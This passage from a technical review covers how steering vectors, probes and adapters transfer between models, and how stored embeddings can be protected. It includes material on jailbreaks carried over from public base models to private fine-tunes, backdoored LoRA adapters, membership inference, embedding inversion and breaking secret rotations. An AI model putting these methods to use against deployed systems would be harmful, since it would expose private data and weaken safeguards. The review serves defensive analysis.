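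Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map between two models' prediction vectors for 100,000 tokens, without running any text through the models, and used it to translate steering vectors. A steering vector works partly by raising the probability of tokens whose prediction vectors point in a similar direction. One of their vectors made Llama 3 choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones. After they translated it from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the tokens closest to it included "simpler" and "immediate". In most of their tests, which covered seven behaviours in Llama 3 and toxic language in GPT-2, translated vectors had effects similar to those of the receiving model's own vectors.

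Bello and colleagues generalized the idea as the Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects the activations at some layer of one to those at some layer of the other. They propose that both models use one large set of features, and each model's activations are a linear projection of those features into a smaller space. The map would first recover the shared features from the source model's activations, then project them into the receiving model's space. The recovery can't be exact in general, because projecting into a smaller space discards information that no later step can restore.

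To test the hypothesis, they fitted maps on ten million tokens of general text and used them to translate steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter one. In one example, the unsteered model continued a sentence by predicting "a new religion", while the model steered towards dogs wrote about a dog-catcher. They also measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer to multiple-choice questions. Its preferences under the translated vectors correlated closely with those under its own steering vectors. But the correlation would be perfect without any steering, because the same model would be answering the same questions both times, so the examples of steered text are more persuasive.

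This success with Gemma 2 is consistent with the poor match that Lee and colleagues found in that family. They compared cosines, and an affine map can connect two spaces whose cosines differ.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such a map loses. They trained pairs of affine maps, one in each direction, and penalised a pair if translating an activation into the other model and back changed it. They then ran the early layers of one model, translated the result, and ran the later layers of the other model on it. The table gives the average error in predicting the next token.

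| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The combined Gemma model performed considerably worse than either model alone, but the same method successfully transferred some steering vectors between the two Gemma models. A map can therefore be too inaccurate to translate a whole activation but still accurate enough to translate one direction within it.

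It is hard to predict which directions will transfer well. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues steered the Gemma models to answer in various European languages, translated vectors worked nearly as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than those for language. In GPT-2, features that track sentence structure mostly transferred well, while features that track meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Probes transferred better than steering vectors. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to translated activations from the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

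### Between families

Transfer between models from unrelated developers matters more for security, and a rotation has worked well there. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, started from 16,384 features of Gemma 2, each with a short description such as "chess-related terminology". They ran 500,000 text passages through Gemma and through models from other families, and fitted maps between the features and the other models' activations. With these maps they could look for the parts of a Llama model that respond to a given concept, or steer the model towards that concept.

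Several maps were tested on 454 Llama features with known meanings. Each map's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank at which the right feature appeared, so a perfect score is 1. The rotation scored 0.97, unconstrained linear regression 0.03 and random guessing 0.015. Steering Llama towards ten concepts, at several layers at once, gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 for no effect to 100 for complete success, the rotation reached 85 and the regression 7. In GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, the rotation reached only about 24.

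The poor results for regression probably reflect this particular fit more than a general weakness of flexible maps. In the test on known features, regression did well with 10,000 passages and much worse with more, although extra data should normally help. Regression with a penalty on large entries has worked in other studies.

Sudakov and colleagues tested MATCHA more broadly, on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs, using the roughly 1,000 conversations in a public dataset. On new prompts, the real activation closest to a translated one came from the same prompt 81 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. When they matched layers by relative depth instead, the figures were 69 to 76 percent. Allowing only one source layer for each reconstructed layer made MATCHA clearly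 worse, so its advantage depends on mixing layers. That advantage was largest between models from different families. Pairs that involved Gemma had the lowest scores.

Their example of a useful tool is a probe that detects hallucination, which here means a wrong answer to a trivia question. They trained it on one model's activations and applied it to translated activations from another. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

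| Where the probe came from | MATCHA | Layers matched by relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| A model of similar size | 0.683 | 0.646 |
| A smaller model | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| A larger model | 0.693 | 0.664 |

These scores are better than chance but too low to rely on a single warning. They may also overstate how much the models share. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so a translated probe could score fairly well by detecting difficulty rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. MATCHA also did better than the other maps at translating steering vectors.

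### From a transformer to a different architecture

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers, in which the activation for each token draws directly on those for earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. A state-space model instead updates a running summary of the text. In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether a probe for harmful requests could transfer between the two architectures. They trained probes on two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and used rotations to carry them to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model.

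On the main test, the translated probe had an AUROC of 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The prompts in that test were easy to tell apart by their wording, but the score stayed at 1.00 on harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording and structure. The score fell to 0.33 when the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing each activation in one model with the other model's activation on a different prompt.

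Perfect scores can hide differences, so they also fitted the probes and the rotation with one category of harm left out at a time. Across the eight categories, the native and translated probes both averaged 0.95. In the hardest category, discrimination, the native probe scored 0.78 and the translated one 0.75. The translated probe also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6, which uses another alternative to attention, and in Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design.

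This is strong evidence that a harm probe can move between very different architectures, but weaker evidence for the researchers' larger claim that the architectures share one representation of harm. The researchers fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts together, so it could have matched the contrast between them and little else. Falcon-Mamba's own probe relies on a harm direction, and a transferred probe that matched that direction would have difficulty with the same categories. The shared pattern of easy and hard categories therefore doesn't show, as the researchers argue, that the map found more than this direction.

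Mismatching all the prompts also breaks the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so this control is inconclusive. A better control would mismatch harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts only with other harmless ones. The researchers also rescaled each dimension of the activations before fitting the rotation, so the complete map stretches some axes. Neither point matters much to someone who only wants a working probe.

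### From a language model to an image generator

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, fitted their maps on harmless text alone, so the maps could not have learned the contrast between safe and unsafe from their training data. They built a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing a similar scene with and without unsafe content. They then used a map fitted on 27,000 harmless captions and passages to carry the direction to an image generator.

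The researchers used 4,703 prompts known to produce unsafe content and measured how often two automatic detectors flagged the resulting images as unsafe. They also measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of reference images. A lower FID is better. The table shows the results for a direction from Llama 3.1, translated by a rotation.

| Image generator | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, random vector | Unsafe, generator's own direction | Unsafe, translated direction | FID, no steering | FID, translated direction |
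|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 34.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 31.5 | 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 31.7 | 73.5 |

The result is convincing for Flux1-Schnell, where a random vector barely changed the unsafe rate and the translated direction reduced it more than the generator's own direction did, with about the same loss of image quality. The 0.2 percent figure for Z-Image-Turbo is much less convincing, because a random vector nearly halved the unsafe rate and the translated direction badly damaged the images. Part of the reduction therefore probably came from disrupting the generator. Maps fitted by ridge regression gave results close to those of each generator's own direction in both safety and quality.

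The transfer is also less surprising than it sounds because the map connected two models that process text. The researchers steered only the image generator's text encoder, which turns the prompt into activations. Two of the four generators use a language model from the Qwen family as their text encoder.

### What an outsider would need

A map that can transfer a safeguard to a model can also transfer a change that weakens the model's safeguards. To use such a map, an outsider needs data to fit it and a way to apply the result. All the studies that fitted maps used both models' activations on the same texts, except for Lee and colleagues, who used token vectors from both models' weights. None of these studies tried to fit a map without paired data, though unpaired methods such as vec2vec have translated embeddings of whole texts. The outsider must also be able to edit the receiving model's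 activations while it runs, though applying a probe only requires reading them.

| Who | Activations for chosen texts | Can edit activations | What these maps offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed service | No | No | Nothing |
| Thief with a copy of some activations | No, unless he can also run the model | No | Nothing without pairs |
| Anyone running an open model | Yes | Yes | A saving in effort and labelled data |
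| The provider of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Reuse of monitoring tools |

Sudakov and colleagues limit their method to open models and to providers working on their own models, because customers of a closed service cannot fit a map or insert a vector. Bosco and Srinivasan likewise point out that an attacker with access only to a deployed service lacks what their method requires.

Someone who has downloaded the receiving model meets the requirements but hardly needs a translation, because he can compute a steering vector directly from two averages, as the researchers did for their native comparisons. Bosco and Srinivasan consider the added risk real but narrow, and expect it mainly for newer architectures with few established tools. Translated embeddings pose a greater threat, because the thief can't run the victim's model and translation gives him something he could not otherwise get.

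In the middle case, an outsider can't see a private model's weights but can obtain its activations for his own texts, as in some of the experiments by Dong and colleagues. He could fit a map between that model and a public one, then use a probe from the public model to infer facts about other people's prompts. None of these studies tested this. With enough labelled texts of his own, he could instead train a probe directly on the private model's activations, so translation would help him most if labels were scarce.

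Providers are in the best position to benefit, since they can run and modify their own models. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a translated direction with a native one, made from a few labelled prompts in the receiving model, and tested both on a kind of harm absent from those labels. With both set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of harmless prompts, the translated direction caught 74.2 percent of the harmful ones and the native direction 62.8 percent. The translated direction was based on many more labels, from the source model, as it would be for a company that has monitored an old model for years and has just built a new one. The translated direction did no better on kinds of harm that the new labels covered.

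## Adapters and models fine-tuned from a common base

An adapter is a file that works as soon as anyone loads it into the right base model, whereas someone has to add a steering vector while the model is running. An outsider might study the adapter, use it as its maker intended, or try to move it to a different base model.

### What the file gives away

An adapter file contains the matrices B and A. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that the file or its web page usually also names the base model, so an outsider knows which model to download. Adapters for image generators are typically about 100 megabytes, while a full model is often more than 5 gigabytes, according to *LoRAShield* (2025).

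An adapter most directly discloses a capability, because anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training without the data or the cost. Some of the capabilities shared this way are harmful. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people. Many were LoRA adapters, and most were on the site Civitai. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the variants targeted women. Civitai has since committed to removing deepfakes of identifiable people, according to an update to the Oxford Internet Institute's *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

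An adapter can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a specific trigger. *LoRATK* (2024) warns that even popular shared adapters may not be safe. Users often fuse several adapters into one, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a fused adapter can keep both the backdoor and the useful skill. Testing the skill therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also notes that users can't verify who trained an adapter, how, or on what data. These experiments show that malicious adapters can spread this way, but not how common they are on public hubs.

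### Traces of the training data

Ran and colleagues tested whether an outsider can tell if a particular text was in an adapter's training data. A fine-tuned model usually predicts its training texts well, but it also predicts simple texts well. An outsider who has the base model can correct for this by comparing the two models' errors:

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_fine-tuned(x)

Here L is the average error in predicting each next token of the text x. A high score means that fine-tuning improved the model's predictions on this text in particular.

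The researchers tried fifteen attacks of this kind. Against adapted versions of Llama 2, they reached AUROCs of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions, where guessing would give 0.5. Using the base model for comparison consistently made the attacks stronger, and other reference models didn't work as well. This is real leakage, but an outsider must already have the exact text being checked, and a score of 0.775 is too low to be sure about any one text.

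An adapter may also reveal what kind of data it was trained on. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets from five domains, such as medicine and computer code. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify an adapter's domain when none of the classifier's training examples came from the same dataset. A separate test measured whether it could identify the exact dataset when its training examples included another adapter trained on that dataset.

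| What the classifier used | Correct domain | Correct dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | 6% |

The 42 percent figure is not firmly established, because its margin of error, after accounting for adapters that share a dataset, includes the 20 percent expected from guessing. Rane's statistics also recorded the size of the weight changes but not their direction, so a better method might find more. The dataset result is more reliable, since it stayed at 100 percent for weights when Rane added adapters trained on fresh samples, which for most datasets barely overlapped with the originals. An outsider who suspects that an adapter was trained on a particular dataset could therefore train another adapter on that dataset and compare the two. Anyone who has both the adapter and its base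 can run the model and so obtain all three kinds of evidence.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for public documents that could substitute for a fine-tuned model's secret training data. They compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then used gradients to select the documents that best matched the change. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents was 80 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for random documents and 88 percent for the expert benchmark. An outsider could therefore reproduce much of the fine-tuned model's skill, but the method doesn't reconstruct the private texts.

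### Moving an adapter to another base

Companies that replace a base model normally have to retrain their adapters. Several groups have tried to avoid this by comparing the two base models' weights. They use singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are output directions. Σ holds the strengths, largest first. The matrix multiplies the amount of each input direction in its input by the corresponding strength and sends the result along the matching output direction.

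Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed an adapter for image generators that changes only these strengths, for up to 320 of the strongest directions in each matrix. With s for the source model and r for the receiving model, they move the update ΔW_s by projecting it onto the receiving matrix's directions:

ΔW_r = U_r U_rᵀ ΔW_s V_r V_rᵀ

This takes no training data and no further training. They apply it only to pairs of matrices whose directions are similar enough.

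A projection can discard parts of an update, but it can't rotate the rest. If the receiving matrix is square and has no zero singular values, the projection returns the original update unchanged. It therefore works only if the same axes already serve the same purposes in both models.

Suppose the source matrix has strength 2 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and the adapter adds 0.5 to the first. One could project this update or copy the instruction "add 0.5 to the strongest direction".

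| Receiving model | Strengths on the two axes | Where the 0.5 belongs | Projection adds it to | Copying the instruction adds it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close relative | 1.4 and 1.5 | First axis | First axis | Second axis |
| A stranger, rotated by a quarter turn | 1 and 2 | Second axis | First axis | Second axis |

In the model fine-tuned from the same base, the first axis has kept its function but is no longer the strongest. In the unrelated model, the functions have moved to different axes, but their order of strength is the same. Projection works only with the fine-tuned model, and copying the instruction works only with the unrelated one.

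Farhadzadeh and colleagues compared these two approaches on real models. They moved an adapter for an artistic style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a smaller model in the same family, and scored the images with HPSv2, which rates image quality and fit to the prompt. The score was 0.307 with projection and 0.124 when they copied the changes in strength directly. An adapter trained on the receiving model scored 0.296. The two models therefore behave like the related models in the example, and the result is evidence that they share axes, not that projection could translate between unrelated models.

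A standard LoRA adapter lost more in the same move, falling from 0.315 to 0.247. The team's successor method, ProLoRA, handles standard adapters, which can also make changes outside the base matrix's own directions. It splits each update into a part along those directions and a part at right angles to them, then projects each part onto its counterpart in the receiving model (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*).

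One test of ProLoRA, a method for transferring adapters between models, used adapters that teach an image generator to draw one particular object, such as someone's dog or backpack. The adapters were moved from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. On a measure of image similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.539 with one trained for it, and 0.501 with one transferred by ProLoRA. Copying the adapter between matching layers already gave 0.475, about two thirds of the gain from an adapter trained for SSD-1B, so most of the transfer came from the models' shared ancestry.

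The LoRA-X paper also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how hard it would be to move an adapter between any two of six image generators. The estimated difficulty was below 0.5 within each of two Stable Diffusion families and higher between them. Farhadzadeh and colleagues describe transfer between families as an open challenge.

### Between families of language models

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Cross-LoRA* for language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their method fits linear maps from the main directions of the source matrix to those of the receiving matrix. But the final projection formula, as printed, multiplies matrices whose sizes match only if the two models have the same width, so it can't be exactly what they ran.

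They report that transferred adapters improved accuracy on four question-answering tests by an average of 0.848 percent over the base model, compared with 0.976 percent for adapters trained directly. However, the sixteen results in their main table average 0.67 and 1.32 percent, respectively. Two results, both on the harder of two science tests, account for about four fifths of the transferred adapters' total gain. In twelve of the sixteen cases, the transferred adapter changed accuracy by 0.3 percent or less, so the base model alone did about as well.

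Directly trained adapters also helped little in many of these tests, so there was little benefit to transfer. A better test would use a skill that the base model clearly lacks. Xia and colleagues also found that results depended on the models' designs, with the steadiest gains between Llama and Qwen models that use similar attention and activation functions. For now, these results are weak evidence that adapters can move between unrelated language models.

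All three methods align weights rather than activations, and they need the weights of both base models. A LoRA-X file is only 0.16 megabytes because it stores little more than the changes in strength, so nobody could rebuild the update without the source model's weights. A thief who stole only the adapter for a secret base model could not use these methods to move it to another model. If the base model is public, he can run the adapter on it and has less reason to move it, though he might want the same capability in a newer model. The published tests covered artistic styles, particular objects, faster image generation and question answering, and did not establish whether a backdoor would survive the move.

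### Descent and convergence

Two models can have similar internal representations because one was developed from the other or both were developed from the same earlier model. Models trained separately can also come to represent inputs in similar ways. Related models usually still share most of the axes of their representation spaces, so a tool made for one may work on another without translation, as soft prompts did among models fine-tuned from the same base. If the models were trained separately, an outsider first has to estimate a map between their representations.

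*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied the risk to companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. The researchers made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public chat models. Jailbreaks worked on a fine-tuned model considerably more often when they were developed on its own base than when they were developed on an unrelated one.

In one experiment, linear probes used a base model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on models fine-tuned from it. The probes were trained using some of the fine-tuned models and tested on another. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, accuracy was about 75 percent or better from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even when the test model had been fine-tuned for mathematics and the others had not.

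The 75 percent accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the jailbreaks worked. In a separate comparison, a standard attack developed on this base succeeded on its descendants for about 24 percent of requests. If the jailbreaks in the probe's test data had the same success rate, always predicting failure would have been right about 76 percent of the time. But accuracy rose with depth, which constant guessing would not explain, and attacks developed with the probes' help worked on descendants more often than the standard attack. The base model therefore probably contains useful information about its descendants' weaknesses.

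An outsider in this setting needs only the public base model and the knowledge that the company used it, and never queries the private model. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore doesn't remove the risk.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Models that share a base can also pass traits to one another through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it chooses cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

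Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally not otherwise. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their theoretical argument. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, under certain conditions training it on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

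This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models' representations converge, because the lists of numbers pass between models as ordinary text and no vector has to fit the receiving model's axes. Two models that differed only by a rotation would give the same outputs, so training on one model's lists should have much the same effect on the other. Training on the lists usually doesn't have this effect between unrelated models, which suggests that they differ in more than their choice of axes.

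Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Such a vector changes the model's preferences, but it also affects unrelated outputs, such as numbers, in ways that depend on the model. In line with this, steering the language model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly instructed Qwen model had written.

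The claim that teacher and student must share a base has since turned out to be too strong. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported tests with small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in their starting weights, training data or design. They counted the cases in which a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
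|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared base, though sharing one makes it far stronger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate what would happen in practice.

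Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its numbers. Preferences then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, these probabilities include those for animal names, even if the text never mentions an animal. When the researchers removed those names from the training signal in one test between two sizes of Pythia, the effect almost disappeared.

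The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. With one adapter, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training (the standing instructions given to a model), but in 13 percent when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 9 percent. However, Tang and colleagues got the effect without an adapter in a small Pythia model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA.

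For adapters with a rank below 64, Nief and colleagues could reproduce most of the effect using only the strongest direction of BA. A trait that is invisible in the training data may therefore be detectable in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, November 2026) described a way to identify the trait from the weights of a single trained student, and it worked for nearly every student tested. The researchers also used students as the text encoder of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often. Some traits never appeared in the images, but the researchers could still identify them from the weights.

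## How embeddings, activations and adapters can be protected

Keeping an encoder secret gives stored vectors little protection. An outsider may be able to identify the encoder from a system's search results, find a closely related one, or translate the vectors into the space of an encoder they own. A company should therefore protect the embeddings of a private text as carefully as the text itself. Zhang and colleagues advise owners not to store embeddings in any database they don't fully trust. On Enron emails, their inversion method had a leakage rate above 80 percent for every encoder they tried.

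Some organisations delete the text and keep only the embeddings so that they hold less personal data. Elaasar and Lopes warn that these organisations may be keeping recoverable text without realising it.

### Access and deletion

The simplest protection is to control who can access the vectors. OWASP recommends strict partitions between groups of users, permission checks inside the vector database, and search logs that nobody can alter. Its 2026 top ten list of LLM risks ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

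These measures don't make search less accurate, and they work against any method of reading vectors. UpGuard and Orca Security found exposed databases, which shows why companies need such measures, but these findings are not evidence that anyone has reconstructed text from stolen vectors.

Deleting a record may not remove its vector. Many vector databases use HNSW, an index that links each vector to some of its neighbours to speed up search, and they may only mark a vector as deleted while leaving it in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that vec2text can still be used on these vectors. The paper proposes encrypting stored vectors with AES, a standard cipher, and regularly changing the key and destroying the old one. Inversion then recovered nothing from the deleted vectors. Any data the company still needs must be re-encrypted with the new key before the old one is destroyed, and the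 system has to decrypt live vectors for ordinary searches.

### What search needs

*TextCrafter* (2025) describes two conflicting goals for a protected embedding, which should be hard to invert but also stay close to the original and give the same results in use. A vector database uses embeddings to rank documents. Given a question with vector q, it has to find the documents whose vectors v have the largest q · v, so the protected embeddings must keep these products in roughly the right order.

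Search and translation without known pairs both depend on the relations between embeddings. A defence that scrambles these relations breaks search, but one that lets anyone with the database compute them also preserves the structure that vec2vec learns from.

### Secret rotations

One popular defence multiplies every stored vector and every query by a secret orthogonal matrix Q. This leaves every dot product unchanged, so search returns the same results. An inversion model trained on the original encoder no longer works, because the vectors now point in unfamiliar directions. In a test on 500 deleted embeddings, *Ghost Vectors* reports that a rotation reduced vec2text's Rouge-L score from 21 to 7, about what random vectors scored in the ALGEN experiments. But the system must store Q to use it. When the attacker read Q from the server's configuration and reversed the rotation, the score rose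 to 22.

A rotation can also fail to protect vectors even if its key stays secret. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested this with a simulated intruder who knew the original and rotated vectors of a few texts. The vectors came from the encoder e5-small and were shortened to 192 numbers each. The intruder estimated the rotation from the known pairs, reversed it on other stolen vectors, and looked for each one's original among 10,000 candidates.

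| Known pairs | Average cosine with the original | Right text ranked first | Right text in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Recovering the whole rotation took about as many pairs as the vectors had dimensions, but a quarter of that number was enough to identify most texts. To identify a text, the intruder needs a list that contains it. In a second test, the intruder searched for 500 private paragraphs among 100,000 others and, with 100 known pairs, found the exact paragraph 99.8 percent of the time. When the collection did not include the private paragraphs, the best match shared only about 3 percent of its words with the right one. The attack reveals which known documents are in the store, but reading unknown ones would also require an inversion model.

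Other secret transformations have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN against a defence that shuffles the numbers in every vector. If all vectors are shuffled in the same way, ALGEN works just as well, because least squares finds an equally good map from the shuffled numbers. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* describes another scheme, which multiplies all vectors by a secret number. This changes their length but not their direction, and cosine similarity depends only on direction.

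Kurilenko did not test a secret rotation against translation without known pairs, so its protection in that case is unproven. A company has little reason to rely on it, because a rotation preserves every relation between the vectors.

### Many keys instead of one

Kurilenko's own scheme, SHARD, uses many rotations, one for each group of records. It leaves a short part of each vector unrotated for a rough first search, groups the records by that part, and rotates the rest of each vector with its group's key. SHARD lowered search quality by at most 0.009 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the first ten results that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

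The extra keys help if the intruder's known pairs are scattered across the whole database. With a single key, 32 pairs were enough to match at least 90 percent of the rotated parts to the right record among 10,000, while with 256 keys it took 8,192 pairs, or about 34 per group. But an intruder who wants one particular record and has that many pairs from its group isn't slowed down by the other 255 keys.

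Kurilenko also ran vec2text on protected vectors from the encoder GTR-base, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the scheme except the keys. Protection lowered token F1 from 0.67 to 0.24, but it rose to 0.45 when the attacker had eight known pairs from the right group. That is about the score from the unrotated part alone. Each version of the test used only 12 news texts, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test.

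Changing the keys after a leak does not prevent records in the new copy from being matched to those in the old one. Rotating a vector preserves its length, and the length of the rotated part alone was enough to match more than 99 percent of 10,000 records between two copies with different keys.

### Noise and its price

Adding random noise blurs the relations instead of preserving them. The version that Morris and colleagues proposed, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* sets it out, is

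protected embedding = φ(x) + λε

where φ(x) is the original embedding, ε is a vector of random numbers and λ sets the strength. The hope is that a little noise will disrupt inversion without harming search. *Shadow Queries* is sceptical, because only very small amounts leave search usable.

Differential privacy turns the amount of noise into a guarantee. (Its ε is a number that measures privacy loss, not the noise vector above.) Suppose D and D′ are two databases that differ in one record, and M is the process that adds noise and publishes the result. For every set S of possible results, the guarantee requires

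P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small and δ is tiny, nobody can learn much about any one record from the published output, whatever else they know. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, but at ε = 512 it has 223 digits, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless.

Kurilenko measured this trade-off on eight combinations of encoder and document collection, with δ set to one in a million. Kurilenko tested privacy by trying, as an intruder would, to match each noisy vector to its clean original among up to 5,000 candidates. The noise lengths below are calculated from the reported settings for a 384-dimensional encoder whose embeddings have length 1.

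| ε | Length of the noise | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Vectors matched to their originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 0.00–0.01 | 0% |
| 512 | 1.4 | 0.02–0.06 | 96–99.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.16 | 0.30–0.68 | 99.5–100% |

The middle row is discouraging because the noise has ruined search, yet the intruder can still identify nearly every record. A noisy vector is usually still closer to its original than to any other text's vector, but search has to detect much smaller differences between documents that are all somewhat relevant. Noise matched SHARD's search quality in only three of the eight cases, all at ε = 32,768.

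Noise aimed at particular content does better. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tested it on STS12, a benchmark for judging how similar two sentences are. At ε = 10, leakage fell from 60 to 19 percent, and the benchmark score fell from 74 to 65. Two earlier noise methods reduced leakage by only 22 percent and lowered the score to 60. The earlier methods use a looser guarantee, metric differential privacy, which gets weaker the further apart two texts are, so an ε of 10 here isn't equivalent to an ε of 10 in Kurilenko's table. Comparing pairs of sentences is also probably easier than ranking a large collection.

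### Encrypted and translated queries

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Kurilenko's system, the user encrypts the query, the server multiplies it by the stored vectors, and only the user can decrypt the resulting scores. In all 315 trials, the top result was the same as without encryption. Scoring 128 candidates typically took between 2.4 and 3 seconds on a desktop computer, and the replies came to 30 megabytes.

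Encrypting only the query hides it and the scores from the server, but the server still needs the stored vectors in unencrypted form. It can also see which candidates the user asked about. Encrypting the stored vectors as well would remove the tension between search and privacy, but Kurilenko considers this too computationally demanding for searching a million documents.

*Transform Before You Query* describes a way to protect a query by translating its embedding. The user embeds a question with their own encoder, then maps the vector approximately into the space of the server's encoder. The approximation is accurate enough for search, lowering Recall@300 (the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 300 results) by about 1 percent. But it is too rough for vec2text to reconstruct the question well, and the tool's Rouge-L score fell from 77 to between 18 and 22. The same imprecision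 limits a thief who translates stolen vectors. The method does not protect the stored documents.

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | Attacks in the reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with destroyed keys | Deleted vectors | Re-encrypting live vectors | Inversion |
| One secret rotation | The direction of the axes | None in ranking | Inversion; known pairs |
| SHARD | The same, group by group | Up to 0.009 in nDCG@10; more traffic | Inversion; known pairs |
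| Noise with a strong guarantee | Nearly everything about a record | Search stops working | Matching to clean originals |
| Concept-aware noise | Part of the sensitive content | 9 points on a similarity benchmark | Inversion |
| Translated queries | The query | About 1% of recall | Inversion |

The last column does not include translation without known pairs, although a thief who has only vectors would have to use that attack.

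### What a failed attack proves

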